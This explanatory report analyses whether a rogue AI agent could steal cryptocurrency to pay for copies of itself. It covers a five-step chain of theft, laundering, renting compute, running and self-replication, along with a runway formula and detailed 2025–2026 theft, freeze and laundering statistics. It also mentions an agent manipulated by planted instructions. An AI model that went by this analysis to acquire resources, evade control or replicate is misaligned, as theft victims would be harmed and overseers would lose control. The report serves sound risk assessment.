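# Whether cryptocurrency theft could pay for self-replicating AI

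## What would it mean for an AI to pay for its own copies with stolen cryptocurrency?

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computers and starts working copies of itself on them without human help. Renting computers costs money, so a system that did this outside anyone's control would need an income, which could come from stolen cryptocurrency. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that earn the money to run themselves and spread across rented machines, and they acknowledge that no complete example exists yet. Whether one could exist depends partly on the system's skill and partly on how much of the stolen money it could spend, compared with the monthly cost of running a large model.

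### Rogue agents and replication

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model selects, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds back the results. A rogue agent is an agent that no person or organisation controls.

Some authors define "rogue" by potential harm instead of lack of human control. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. That definition includes a system working faithfully for a murderous owner but excludes an ownerless agent that rents one server and harms nobody. The test of control is more useful for a question about money, because an agent with an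 owner has somebody to pay its bills. This test is also close to the usual meaning of "loss of control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The same document notes that people might cause this deliberately by releasing a highly autonomous system, so a rogue agent need not have escaped.

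The standard explanation for why such a system would look for money is the instrumental convergence thesis. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both help with almost any objective. The thesis is a theoretical argument about the agent's motives, and whether the theft would be profitable can be studied without settling them.

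The idea of testing AI systems for this ability goes back to METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates METR's proposal to July 2023. The paper that set it out, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and broke it into four parts. The system must be able to make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime"; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. (A model's weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Whoever has a copy of them, and suitable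 hardware, has the model.)

One of the twelve tasks in that paper was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. None of the four agents tested, which the team had built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, succeeded. The one that got furthest created a wallet but then got stuck repeatedly searching for its credentials. These agents used 2023 models, so their failure is weak evidence about what today's models can do.

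Kinniment and colleagues did not require a system to be able to break out of its developer's computers, because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Later definitions tend to focus on the copying itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A system could meet that definition even if its copy ran on a machine that someone else paid for and would shut down when the payments ended.

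### Keys instead of names

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together. Each stores a full copy, and they add a new transaction only once enough of them agree on it, after which it is very hard to alter. A bitcoin, or a unit of ether on the Ethereum blockchain, exists only as a ledger entry under an address. Each address has a private key, a long secret number, and whoever knows the key can sign a transfer out of the address. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who made it. A wallet is the software or device that holds the keys. Many people leave their keys with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for customers. The exchange then controls the money and can refuse a withdrawal.

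Some blockchains can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds and pay them out by their own rules. Developers have used them to build lending and trading services that run without a bank or broker, known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. Because a contract pays whenever its code permits, a mistake in the code can let a stranger empty it. Stablecoins are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. They avoid the price swings of bitcoin or ether, which helps anyone with monthly bills in dollars, but a company usually issues them and can often freeze the tokens at a given address.

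Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain why a rogue agent might want cryptocurrency in particular by comparing it with banking. Ordinary money generally passes through a financial institution, which must verify its customer's identity (a check called KYC, for "know your customer") and can halt a payment, freeze an account or often reverse a mistake. A blockchain has no such institution in the middle. Addresses carry no names, and nobody has the general power to stop or undo a transfer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, identify the same features as relevant to AI, including the ability to create accounts and move funds without registration or identification. An AI system is not a legal person and would struggle to open a bank account, but it can store the secret number needed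 to spend cryptocurrency.

People now routinely give AI agents cryptocurrency wallets to manage. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. They conclude from such access that acquiring cryptocurrency is so close to acquiring resources in general that the ability to use it should itself count as a dangerous capability and a stepping stone to self-replication.

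The conclusion is open to dispute, and the two authors list many of the objections themselves. Exchanges and other services that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods can require customers to identify themselves. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and investigators can follow stolen funds from address to address on the public ledger. Transactions are usually irreversible, but Ethereum has been rolled back at least once. Most of these obstacles arise when the holder tries to use the money. An agent with a private key controls a balance, but the owner of a data centre does not have to accept it as rent. Allen and colleagues, who generally favour the technology, concede that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments. The case that a rogue agent could store money in cryptocurrency is therefore much stronger than the case that it could pay with it.

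Theft is also only one way for an AI to get the money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which a power-seeking agent funds extra computing through bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. Qu and colleagues discuss freelance work and trading, but warn that an agent which optimises for revenue may discover that illicit activity pays substantially better. Stolen money has drawbacks that wages lack, because it tends to arrive in lump sums and its former owner is looking for it.

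### From a theft to a copy

To pay for a copy of itself with stolen cryptocurrency, an AI agent has to complete five steps, which can fail in different ways. It has to steal the cryptocurrency, keep and launder it, buy computing with it, run on that computing, and copy itself.

Stealing cryptocurrency means gaining control of someone else's funds, either by obtaining a private key or by using an exploit, a working attack that profits from a software flaw. An agent that cannot do this has to earn money honestly or find a sponsor. But a failed theft may cost it little, so it can keep trying as long as it has the resources to keep running.

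The gross theft is the market value of the assets at the moment the agent steals them. The agent must then launder the funds, which means moving them so that their origin is hidden and others will accept them. If laundering fails, the agent is left with a large, publicly visible balance that it can't spend. It can also lose the money to another thief, and a rogue agent couldn't go to the police. Marino and Juels report that an attacker used planted instructions to make a popular agent called AIxbt send away ether worth $100,000.

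The agent would then have to spend the usable proceeds on computers, which it could not do if no provider would rent to it. It could also get computers without money, by hacking into them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models could break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install working copies of a model there. An agent that could do this reliably against defended machines would need much less income, although the machines' owners would have every reason to remove it.

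Running is the only step that has to continue without interruption. The theft can happen once, but rent is due every month, along with the smaller costs that Qu and colleagues include for outside tools, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. They also note that an agent that relies on one host, or on one account that requires an identity check, stops when somebody shuts down that host or account, however much money the agent has. They describe this as the weak point of the second of their four levels of independence.

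If an agent can pay its own costs but cannot copy itself, it may last for some time, but one alert provider can shut it down permanently. Running several copies in different places lets it survive a single shutdown, as long as new copies start faster than people remove them.

The money side of this chain reduces to a short formula. Let *G* be the gross theft, *k* the share of it that survives freezing, returns, fees and price losses, *c* the monthly cost of one copy and *n* the number of copies. The spendable proceeds are *kG*, and the runway, meaning the time the money lasts if no more comes in, is

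runway in months = *kG* / (*n* × *c*).

As an invented example, suppose an agent steals $1 million and keeps half, and each copy costs $10,000 a month to run. The agent could run one copy for 50 months or ten copies for five months.

The formula assumes that the other links hold, which is optimistic. If each of the five held 80% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. Real links are not independent (an agent skilled enough to steal is probably better than average at the rest), and some allow second attempts, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the odds fall when several moderately reliable links must all hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) made a similar point about loss of control in general, which would require an AI to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. The report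 concluded that, as of February 2026, AI systems could not yet combine capabilities to this degree.

### Which model, and to what end

The monthly cost *c* depends heavily on where the agent's model comes from.

The cheapest arrangement to set up is an agent that calls a company's model through an account and pays for what it uses. The agent can use a very capable model without specialised hardware, and needs only a modest server for its scaffolding, memory and keys. But the company holds the weights, and Air and colleagues note that such a model cannot transfer them, so a "copy" is just another set of scaffolding calling the same service. The company can also close the account at any time, so it is doubtful that such an agent is fully outside human control.

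An agent built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, can make complete copies of itself, including the weights, and nobody can withdraw the model from it. However, it must find its own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which large models run. The smaller models that Air and colleagues tested ran on one or two data-centre GPUs, but the largest open-weight models need considerably more. The best open-weight models have also generally been less capable than the best closed ones.

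The agent could also run on stolen frontier weights, meaning the weights of a leading model that its developer had kept private. The thief might be a person or the model itself. This agent would combine the ability of the first arrangement with the independence of the second. It would also need the most hardware, probably at least one server with eight data-centre GPUs for each copy. Before the agent could steal any cryptocurrency, the thief would have to steal the weights from a well-defended company.

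A rogue agent running on a small model would cost little to keep running but would probably steal little, while one running on a large model may steal more but would need to, because it costs more to run. Comparing how much the best closed models can steal with the running costs of a small open-weight model would therefore greatly overstate the agent's ability to pay for its own copies.

The sum required also depends on whether the agent is trying only to survive or also to reproduce. To survive, it needs to keep one copy running, so its bill is roughly constant and a single good theft might cover it for a long while. Bengio regards an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce as the most dangerous case. Such an entity needs more money because every new copy adds its own rent. A single theft can support many copies only for a short time, so lasting growth needs an income that grows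 with the population. Theft can provide that income if each new copy steals as much as the first one did, but not if all the copies are targeting the same few badly protected wallets and contracts.

Kinniment and colleagues suggested that a large population of copies might be able to train a better successor, and listed this together with cheaper improvements such as fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a little further training. Building a new frontier model from scratch takes very large numbers of chips working together for weeks or months, which costs far more than keeping a few copies running for years. An agent could therefore be self-funding, in the sense of covering its own running costs over a stated period, without ever being able to afford to train a frontier model.

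## How much do human thieves take, and what does a typical theft bring?

Human thieves took between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, depending on the estimate, and around $9 billion in the first ten months of 2026. These totals are a poor guide to *G*, the gross theft in the runway formula, because a few very large thefts account for most of the money. Half of the incidents the security company CertiK recorded in 2025 brought the thief less than about $104,000.

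### Why the yearly totals differ

Because the ledger is public, outsiders can often see a theft soon after it happens and put a dollar value on it, and several companies keep running counts. Chainalysis, which traces blockchain transactions, counted $3.41 billion in thefts from January to early December 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). The security company CertiK's annual report, *Hack3d*, gives $3.35 billion for the whole year. Another security company, Hacken, counted $4.00 billion. The data site DefiLlama, whose numbers Frances (2026) compared with CertiK's, had the lowest count, $2.72 billion.

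The totals differ mostly because the trackers count different things as theft. Hacken includes $952 million from phishing, in which thieves trick people into giving up access to their funds, and $317 million from rug pulls, in which the people behind a project disappear with its investors' money. CertiK includes $723 million from phishing. Chainalysis includes thefts from wallets that belong to individuals rather than to exchanges or other services, which it put at $713 million, according to ForkLog. Without these categories, the four totals are close.

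| Tracker | Total for 2025 | Subtracted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis (to early December) | $3.41 billion | $0.71 billion (personal wallets) | $2.70 billion |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion | $0.72 billion (phishing) | $2.63 billion |
| Hacken | $4.00 billion | $1.27 billion (phishing and rug pulls) | $2.74 billion |
| DefiLlama | $2.72 billion | nothing | $2.72 billion |

The match may be partly luck, since the subtracted categories differ and one count stops early. Still, it suggests that the trackers largely agree on how much thieves took from exchanges and DeFi services and disagree mainly about which other losses to include.

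Some trackers define cryptocurrency theft very broadly. The security company PeckShield estimated losses of $268.8 million for November 2026, about half of it from an attack on a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* explains that the attackers moved money from the bank's own account to other financial institutions. The bank said only that they may have converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards.

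The numbers for single incidents are also less exact than they look. In June 2026 somebody emptied an automated trading program on Ethereum, and its operator claimed a loss of $15 million. Hacken (2026) recorded that amount but noted that the independently verified figure was about $7.5 million. Trackers also revise past totals. Hacken's report for 2025 implies that thieves took about $2.85 billion in 2024, but the quarterly figures for 2024 in its later report add up to $2.46 billion.

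The trackers' totals are proportionally closer for 2026. DefiLlama counted $8.74 billion by 31 October and CertiK $9.2 billion, and most of the money in both counts comes from one theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. Frances calculates that without the Binance theft, DefiLlama's figure would be $2.38 billion, about 5% less than in the same ten months of 2025. Hacken's figures for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to a similar $2.43 billion. CertiK counted another $268.2 million in November, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026).

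DefiLlama's annual totals for 2021 to 2024 range from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion (CryptoPotato, *Crypto Has Lost 57 Cents to Hackers for Every Dollar Earned*, 2026). Excluding Binance, 2026 has been a fairly ordinary year by value, but the number of incidents has been unusually high. DefiLlama listed 325 through October, compared with 120 in the same months of 2025.

### A few thefts make up most of the money

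A single theft can distort a year's total. In the largest theft of 2025, on 21 February, thieves took cryptocurrency worth nearly $1.5 billion, mostly ether, from Bybit, one of the largest exchanges. The FBI soon blamed North Korea (Fortune, 2025) and named a group known as TraderTraitor. Bybit's wallet required several people to approve each transfer. The attackers "broke the UI that signers trusted" (*DPRK Crypto Threats Report*) and left the wallet's smart contract alone, so the exchange's own staff approved the theft. (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name.) CertiK classes the incident as a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victim through a supplier.

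The Bybit theft alone made up about 44% of the cryptocurrency Chainalysis counted as stolen in 2025. The three largest thefts made up 69% of the losses from exchanges and other services. Asia Times reports that the year's largest theft was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one, a ratio Chainalysis had not seen in any earlier year.

The mean is therefore a poor measure of an ordinary theft. CertiK's mean for 2025 was $5.32 million per incident, about 50 times its median of $103,996. Its figures imply roughly 630 incidents, and leaving out the Bybit theft would lower the mean to about $3.0 million but hardly change the median. Between 2024 and 2025, the mean rose by two thirds while the median fell by more than a third.

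The amounts stolen were larger in the third quarter of 2026, but a few thefts again made up most of the total. Hacken counted $1.18 billion stolen in 107 incidents, with a mean of about $11 million and a median of $670,000. Thieves took less than $10 million in 98 of the incidents. The four largest thefts made up 80% of the total, and the other 103 averaged about $2.3 million.

For an agent that manages one theft, the median is the better forecast. The mean matters only if the agent can steal many times and can carry out the very large thefts. If its successes were random draws from that quarter's 107 incidents, it would need about 18 of them for an even chance of getting at least one of the four largest. Real thefts are not random draws, and an agent that can only manage the easier ones might never carry out a large one.

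The two medians, $104,000 and $670,000, come from different periods and different kinds of list. CertiK's list contains 248 phishing incidents, more than any other type. A list that excluded small thefts would have a higher median even if thieves behaved the same way, and every list is missing some unreported thefts. The true median is probably lower than either figure.

The typical theft is certainly smaller if personal wallets count. Chainalysis recorded 158,000 thefts from them in 2025, affecting at least 80,000 victims. The thefts totaled $713 million, or about $4,500 each. Even that average may overstate the typical theft. Hacken describes a $330 million theft from an elderly American and a $50 million theft from a user who copied the wrong address. If Chainalysis's total includes both, the remaining thefts averaged only about $2,100. The total was also less than half of the $1.5 billion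 that thieves took from personal wallets in 2024. According to ForkLog, Chainalysis attributes the drop to attackers now going after more people for smaller sums.

### Stolen keys and flawed code

Most of the money comes from what Hacken calls access-control failures, in which attackers compromise private keys or the people and systems that approve transfers. These made up 53% of Hacken's total for 2025, while flaws in smart contracts made up 13%. The gap was wider in the second quarter of 2026, when thieves took $675 million in 21 access-control incidents, an average of $32 million each, and $88 million in 44 incidents involving contract flaws, an average of $2 million.

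In the third quarter, contract flaws again accounted for most of the incidents, 71 out of 107, but only $228 million of the $1.18 billion lost. That is about $3.2 million per incident, compared with about $26 million for everything else. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data from the security company Blockaid. Nearly four in five attacks in that half targeted code, but misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion lost. In November, eleven wallet breaches made up $207.6 million of the $268.2 million that CertiK counted.

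These shares depend on how the trackers classify a few large cases. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service, by deceiving the system that confirmed transfers between blockchains. Hacken counts this as an infrastructure failure. If it had counted the theft as a contract flaw, the share of second-quarter losses due to such flaws would have risen from 11% to about half. But reclassifying one incident barely changes the finding that contract flaws are frequent and usually bring thieves less.

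Of the two kinds, contract thefts are the closer comparison for an AI agent working alone, because it would not have to win anybody's trust first. What such a theft brings varies enormously:

- The largest contract theft in Hacken's report for 2025 took $128 million from Balancer, a trading service, through a rounding error. It made up a quarter of the year's contract losses.
- In the second quarter of 2026 the largest theft due purely to a contract flaw brought $18.4 million, from a service called Rhea Finance.
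- Three thefts from old contracts that their developers had replaced but not removed brought $4 million, $2.1 million and $1.34 million.
- Six thefts that exploited faulty handling of token destruction or reserves averaged about $162,000.
- Two thefts through reentrancy, a flaw that developers have known about for years, brought $70,000 between them.

Realistic values of *G* for a successful contract theft therefore range from tens of thousands of dollars to a few million, with a small chance of much more. An agent that could only rob individuals would need more than 220 personal-wallet thefts, at $4,500 each, to reach $1 million.

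### How well human thefts predict an AI's earnings

All of these figures describe thefts that worked. If a thief examines 500 contracts and finds nothing worth taking, no tracker records it. That matters because an agent has to pay for its failures too. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *a* is what the attempt costs, the expected gain from one attempt is

*pG* − *a*.

Because the trackers record only successful thefts, they provide evidence about *G* but none about *p*. In an invented example, a successful theft brings $670,000 and each attempt costs $1,000. Before any losses from freezing and laundering, the agent would gain an average of $12,400 per attempt if 1 in 50 attempts succeeded, but lose an average of $330 if 1 in 1,000 did.

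The trackers also don't show what an individual thief earns, because they count incidents, and one incident may be the work of one person or of a large organisation. Hacken attributes about 40% of the funds stolen in 2024 and 2025 to TraderTraitor alone, but does not estimate how many people work for it. One thief may also have committed many of the 158,000 personal-wallet thefts. Ten thefts per thief would mean an income of about $45,000 a year, and a thousand per thief would mean $4.5 million. To judge whether theft could support an agent, we would want to know how yearly income is distributed across everyone who tries it, including those who earn nothing, but nobody has published this.

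The companies behind these counts also sell security services, so they benefit when theft looks common and costly. CertiK ends its report by inviting readers to hire it for security testing and audits, and Hacken recommends its own double-audit service in its report for 2025. That incentive is a reason to distrust the broadest totals and the more alarming commentary, but probably not the basic record of large thefts, which outsiders can check on public ledgers. Hacken also reports some findings that do little to promote its audits, such as its conclusion that a conventional code audit would have caught neither of the two largest thefts of the second quarter.

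The biggest difficulty is that groups backed by the North Korean state take the largest sums. Hacken attributes about half of all losses in 2025, or $2.04 billion, to North Korean groups, along with about 90% of losses from access-control failures. According to The Record, Chainalysis attributes 76% of the value stolen from services to North Korea, a comparison that excludes personal wallets. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes North Korean agents who have worked inside DeFi projects for years under false identities and pass what they learn to hacking teams. Other groups pose as recruiters or investors and persuade their targets to install malicious software.

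The average theft is much smaller when North Korean thefts are excluded. In the second quarter of 2026, North Korean groups carried out two of the 67 incidents Hacken counted and took $577 million of the $764 million stolen. The other 65 averaged $2.9 million. That average is a fairer starting point for estimating what an agent without state backing could steal, although some of those thieves also had accomplices, inside knowledge or years of experience.

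An AI agent might earn more than the record of human thefts suggests, because it could examine far more contracts than a person can or keep up many false identities at once. But the largest thefts also take long preparation. One of the two North Korean thefts that quarter took $285 million from Drift, a trading service, in about twelve minutes, after the attackers had spent roughly six months gaining the trust of Drift's staff. A rogue agent that tried the same approach would have to pay six months of running costs, including rent on its computers, before it received anything.

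## How much of a theft can be spent, and how soon?

The share of a gross theft that the thief can eventually spend, *k* in the runway formula, depends on two kinds of loss. If *f* is the share frozen or returned, and *l* is the share of the remainder lost to fees and prices, then

spendable proceeds = *G* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *l*),

and *k* is the product of the two brackets. The money also arrives after a delay. An agent that pays $10,000 a month in rent and waits 45 days for its proceeds needs $15,000 from somewhere else in the meantime.

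### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of wallets belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The tracing company TRM Labs, cited in CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea*, found that the money left on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Elliptic, another tracing company, puts the total at $6.43 billion, and TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* (2026) puts it at $6.7 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, more than four times the size of the Bybit theft.

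The attackers prepared for months. Binance says they first compromised an engineer through a fake job interview and then reached other employees who worked on its wallets (Mint, *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*). The exchange has since replaced the stolen assets from profits and emergency funds.

Two days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. The Block noted that the FBI did not disclose its evidence in the alert. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs had already used public ledger activity to link the theft to earlier North Korean ones. North Korea denies involvement.

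Freezing began almost at once. Binance said on 30 October that it and its partners had frozen roughly $3 billion. Elliptic verified $2.85 billion, or 44% of its total, and the US Justice Department's figure on 12 November was "more than $2.7 billion". Stablecoins made up 94% of the amount Elliptic verified. Elliptic found no frozen funds on the Bitcoin blockchain. The thieves held about $3.25 billion in assets that, like bitcoin, have no issuer who could freeze them.

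The Justice Department has court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen $2.7 billion. Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) explains that the government would typically file a forfeiture claim next, and a judge would decide who has a legitimate claim to the funds. Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports that Binance also won a freezing order there. These proceedings matter much less to an estimate of *f* than to Binance, because a thief loses the use of the money at the first freeze. The Abu Dhabi order also cannot stop transfers out of wallets that the thieves control, as UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* points out.

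The thieves moved the unfrozen money quickly at first. Elliptic counted at least 65,000 transactions in the first week, but only around 90,000 in total by late November. On 20 November, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. If that figure excludes the frozen assets, as it seems to, about $1.2 billion had either gone elsewhere or been lost to costs and price changes. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said there was little evidence that anyone had turned the stolen cryptocurrency into cash. The thieves may therefore have had very little cash from the theft, the largest in cryptocurrency's history, three weeks after it happened.

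### The Tron portion as a worked example

About a tenth of the money was on Tron, a blockchain that carries a large volume of stablecoins. An analyst known as SomaXBT traced this portion in enough detail to fill in the formula, and The Block published the figures:

- The thieves took about $628 million on Tron.
- Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $378.7 million of it, so *f* is about 60%.
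- That left roughly $249 million, of which the thieves moved $242 million in two days.
- About $22 million of the $242 million went on fees, price changes and slippage (the worse price that traders get when their own large orders move the market), so *l* is about 9%.

The result is

*k* = (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.36.

If the last few million fare the same way, the thieves keep about $227 million of the $628 million.

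This figure is low for the Binance theft as a whole because stablecoins are the easiest assets to freeze. If *f* is Elliptic's 44% and the same 9% loss applies everywhere, *k* is about 0.51.

The thieves also lost part of the 9% because they moved the money quickly. They lost about 12% on one of their routes. Global Ledger, a company that sells tracing software, writes in its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) that North Korean groups show no apparent concern about such losses. A thief with less to move, or more time, might lose a smaller share.

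On the other hand, the cryptocurrency left after these deductions is still stolen and has a visible history, so an exchange could freeze some of it later. The 9% also doesn't appear to include a commission for whoever finally exchanges the cryptocurrency for clean money. If that commission were 20% (an invented figure), *k* for the Tron portion would fall from 0.36 to 0.29.

### Freezes and returns in other thefts

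The Binance freeze was unusually successful. Global Ledger traced 255 thefts from 2025, worth $4.04 billion, and found that companies had frozen 9.5% of the money and victims had recovered 6.5%. Another 48.8% was unspent, meaning it had never moved or had stopped moving. The remaining 35% had gone to other services or owners.

| Theft | Amount taken | Frozen or returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
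| Binance, October 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Mercado Bitcoin, November 2026 | $49 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | $111 million | 8% |
| FTX, November 2022 | $477 million | $31 million | 6% |
| All 255 thefts of 2025 | $4.04 billion | $648 million | 16% |

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* (2026) gives researchers' estimates for Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest exchange. Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* reports Elliptic's figures for FTX, an exchange that was collapsing when the theft happened. The FTX figures cover only an early freeze by Tether.

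With *f* at 16% and *l* at 9%, *k* for the thefts of 2025 would be about 0.76 if the thieves can eventually spend everything they still hold, and about 0.32 if they can never spend any of the unspent half. For CertiK's median theft of about $104,000, those values give roughly $79,000 and $33,000. Global Ledger thinks the thieves are mostly waiting for attention to fade, which would favour the higher figure, but some may have found no buyer.

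The frozen share also varied widely within 2025. Companies froze $379 million in the first half of the year and only $5.8 million in the second, which was less than 1% of what thieves took in those months. The first-half figure includes $84 million that was not really frozen. The attackers who robbed Nobitex, an Iranian exchange, sent it to addresses from which nobody can retrieve it, as a symbolic act. Without that sum, the frozen share for the year would be about 7.4%.

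Hacken reported a much higher recovery rate, 33%, for the third quarter of 2026. A few large thefts dominated that quarter, so one or two recoveries could account for most of the money recovered. If every thief lost a third of the stolen money to recovery and 9% of the remainder to costs, *k* would be 0.61.

Returned money should be treated separately, because the thief often chooses to return it. Some victims let the thief keep part of the money as a bounty for returning the rest. Global Ledger cites the theft from GMX, a trading service, where such a deal brought back about 90%. Loopscale, a lending service, got everything back after promising to take no legal action if the thief met a deadline. A human thief gives up the money partly to avoid prison. A rogue agent can't be imprisoned, but it might still prefer to keep a tenth quickly and safely than to hold a larger sum it could lose.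 An agent that never made such a deal would have a lower *f* than the human record suggests, at least for contract thefts, where thieves return money more readily than a state-backed group does.

### Weeks, not minutes

Thieves move stolen cryptocurrency almost immediately, though transfers between their own wallets don't pay for anything. In the fastest case of 2025, the first transfer came two seconds after the theft, and in about 76% of thefts the money moved before the public knew about the theft.

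Global Ledger measured how long it took for the last of the money to reach an exchange or a mixer, a service that pools many users' funds to obscure where they came from. The average was 9.3 days, rising from 8 days in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second. That average is misleading on its own, because it covers only the thieves who finished, in about 56% of cases. Within a day, 28% had finished; within a week, 42%; and within 29 days, 50%. Counting the unfinished cases, the typical theft therefore took about four weeks or longer. (Some of the unfinished thefts were recent when Global Ledger examined them, so the true median may be a little shorter.)

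Even then the money isn't necessarily spendable. Global Ledger stops timing when it can no longer follow the funds, and the thief may still have to retrieve them. Chainalysis gives a longer time for North Korean groups, which usually take about 45 days to launder a large theft. At that pace the Binance money would have been laundered by about 13 December 2026, but the groups have never had to launder so much at once.

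Individual cases are consistent with a wait of weeks. In April 2026, within days of taking roughly $300 million from KelpDAO, thieves were routing about $175 million of it through services that obscure its origin, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). Laundering was slower after the theft of $282 million from a wallet on 10 January 2026. Nine days later, CertiK could link only about $63 million in mixer deposits to the theft, according to FXStreet's *CertiK links $63M in Tornado Cash deposits to $282M wallet compromise* (2026).

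An AI agent that worked without rest would probably not shorten the wait much, because thieves have already largely automated that part. Elliptic found that the main wallet distributing the Binance money on Tron paid out every hour for 31 hours straight, whereas the laundering after the Bybit theft had followed human working hours. Robinson told The Block that the pattern was too repetitive to look like the work of AI agents. He thought that people were making the decisions and scripts were doing the repetitive work. Scripts can't shorten the wait for investigators to lose interest or speed up the search for someone willing to take the money.

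Waiting is also harder for an agent than for a government. North Korea can leave a billion dollars untouched for a year, but an agent with rent to pay can do so only if it has other money. If the agent holds bitcoin or ether to avoid a freeze, the price may also fall while it waits.

### Do small thefts keep a larger share?

The proceeds of a small theft are plausibly easier to spend than those of a large one. A theft of $6 billion brings in the FBI, the stablecoin issuers and every tracing company, while a theft of $100,000 may get attention only from the victim. Some victims never report the theft, so nobody warns exchanges about the addresses involved. Small sums are also easier to sell. The FTX thief lost significant amounts to slippage, and people who spoke to Blockworks thought the size of the sum might hinder its laundering.

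Some of Global Ledger's figures are consistent with this. Three thefts (from Nobitex, Bybit and the trading service Cetus) accounted for 83% of the money it counted as frozen in 2025. In the other 252 thefts, companies froze about $66 million, roughly 3% of what those thieves took. But many of the 252 were large, and Global Ledger doesn't break down frozen or returned funds by the size of the theft.

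Individual cases don't show clearly whether the size of a theft affects how much can be spent either. Mercado Bitcoin lost far less than Bybit, but issuers froze a larger share of the stolen funds. The type of asset probably explains this better than the size of the theft, since the Bybit thieves took mostly ether, which no issuer can freeze. People who steal large amounts also tend to be better at laundering. Marcin Zarakowski, who runs the recovery company Recoveris, says in Global Ledger's report that less experienced criminals, some of them now using AI tools, often launder inefficiently, which gives investigators more time.

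Investigators may also link an agent's small thefts and treat them as one large case. Global Ledger connected the Bybit theft to two much smaller ones because the thieves had reused wallets. An agent that supported itself by theft would have to avoid leaving such links for as long as it kept stealing.

A thief who stole around $100,000 in a single theft seems more likely than not to keep a larger share than the 36% in the Tron example. The 2025 data are compatible with a share of 80% or 90%, but also with a much lower one if the thief couldn't find a way to cash out.

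### What professional launderers provide

People who steal large sums rarely do all the laundering themselves. Professional launderers take the stolen cryptocurrency and give the thief money that other people will accept, keeping a share. CoinGeek's *2025's crypto criminals*, drawing on Chainalysis, reports that much of the $6.75 billion that North Korea has stolen in total passes through mixers, transfers between blockchains, and "Chinese-language money movement and guarantee services". A guarantee service handles deals between criminals who don't know each other, typically by holding a deposit until both sides have done what they promised.

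A launderer's main advantage over most thieves is a supply of people with accounts. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that launderers working for drug traffickers, scam centres and North Korean hackers moved money through well-known exchanges. The Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, was still sending about $1 million a day to customer accounts at Binance in July 2025, two months after US authorities had flagged it as a "primary money laundering concern". ICIJ traced more than $408 million in all. It also learned that a Russian launderer who specialised in moving North Korean cryptocurrency had an account at the exchange HTX. These accounts show that identity checks did not keep launderers out of large exchanges, but also that laundering still depends on people who can hold an account.

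The Binance money may be going the same way. By November, the laundering had become concentrated in particular hours of the day. Robinson said this could mean the hackers were handing the funds to launderers in China, though UA.News adds that the timing is not conclusive.

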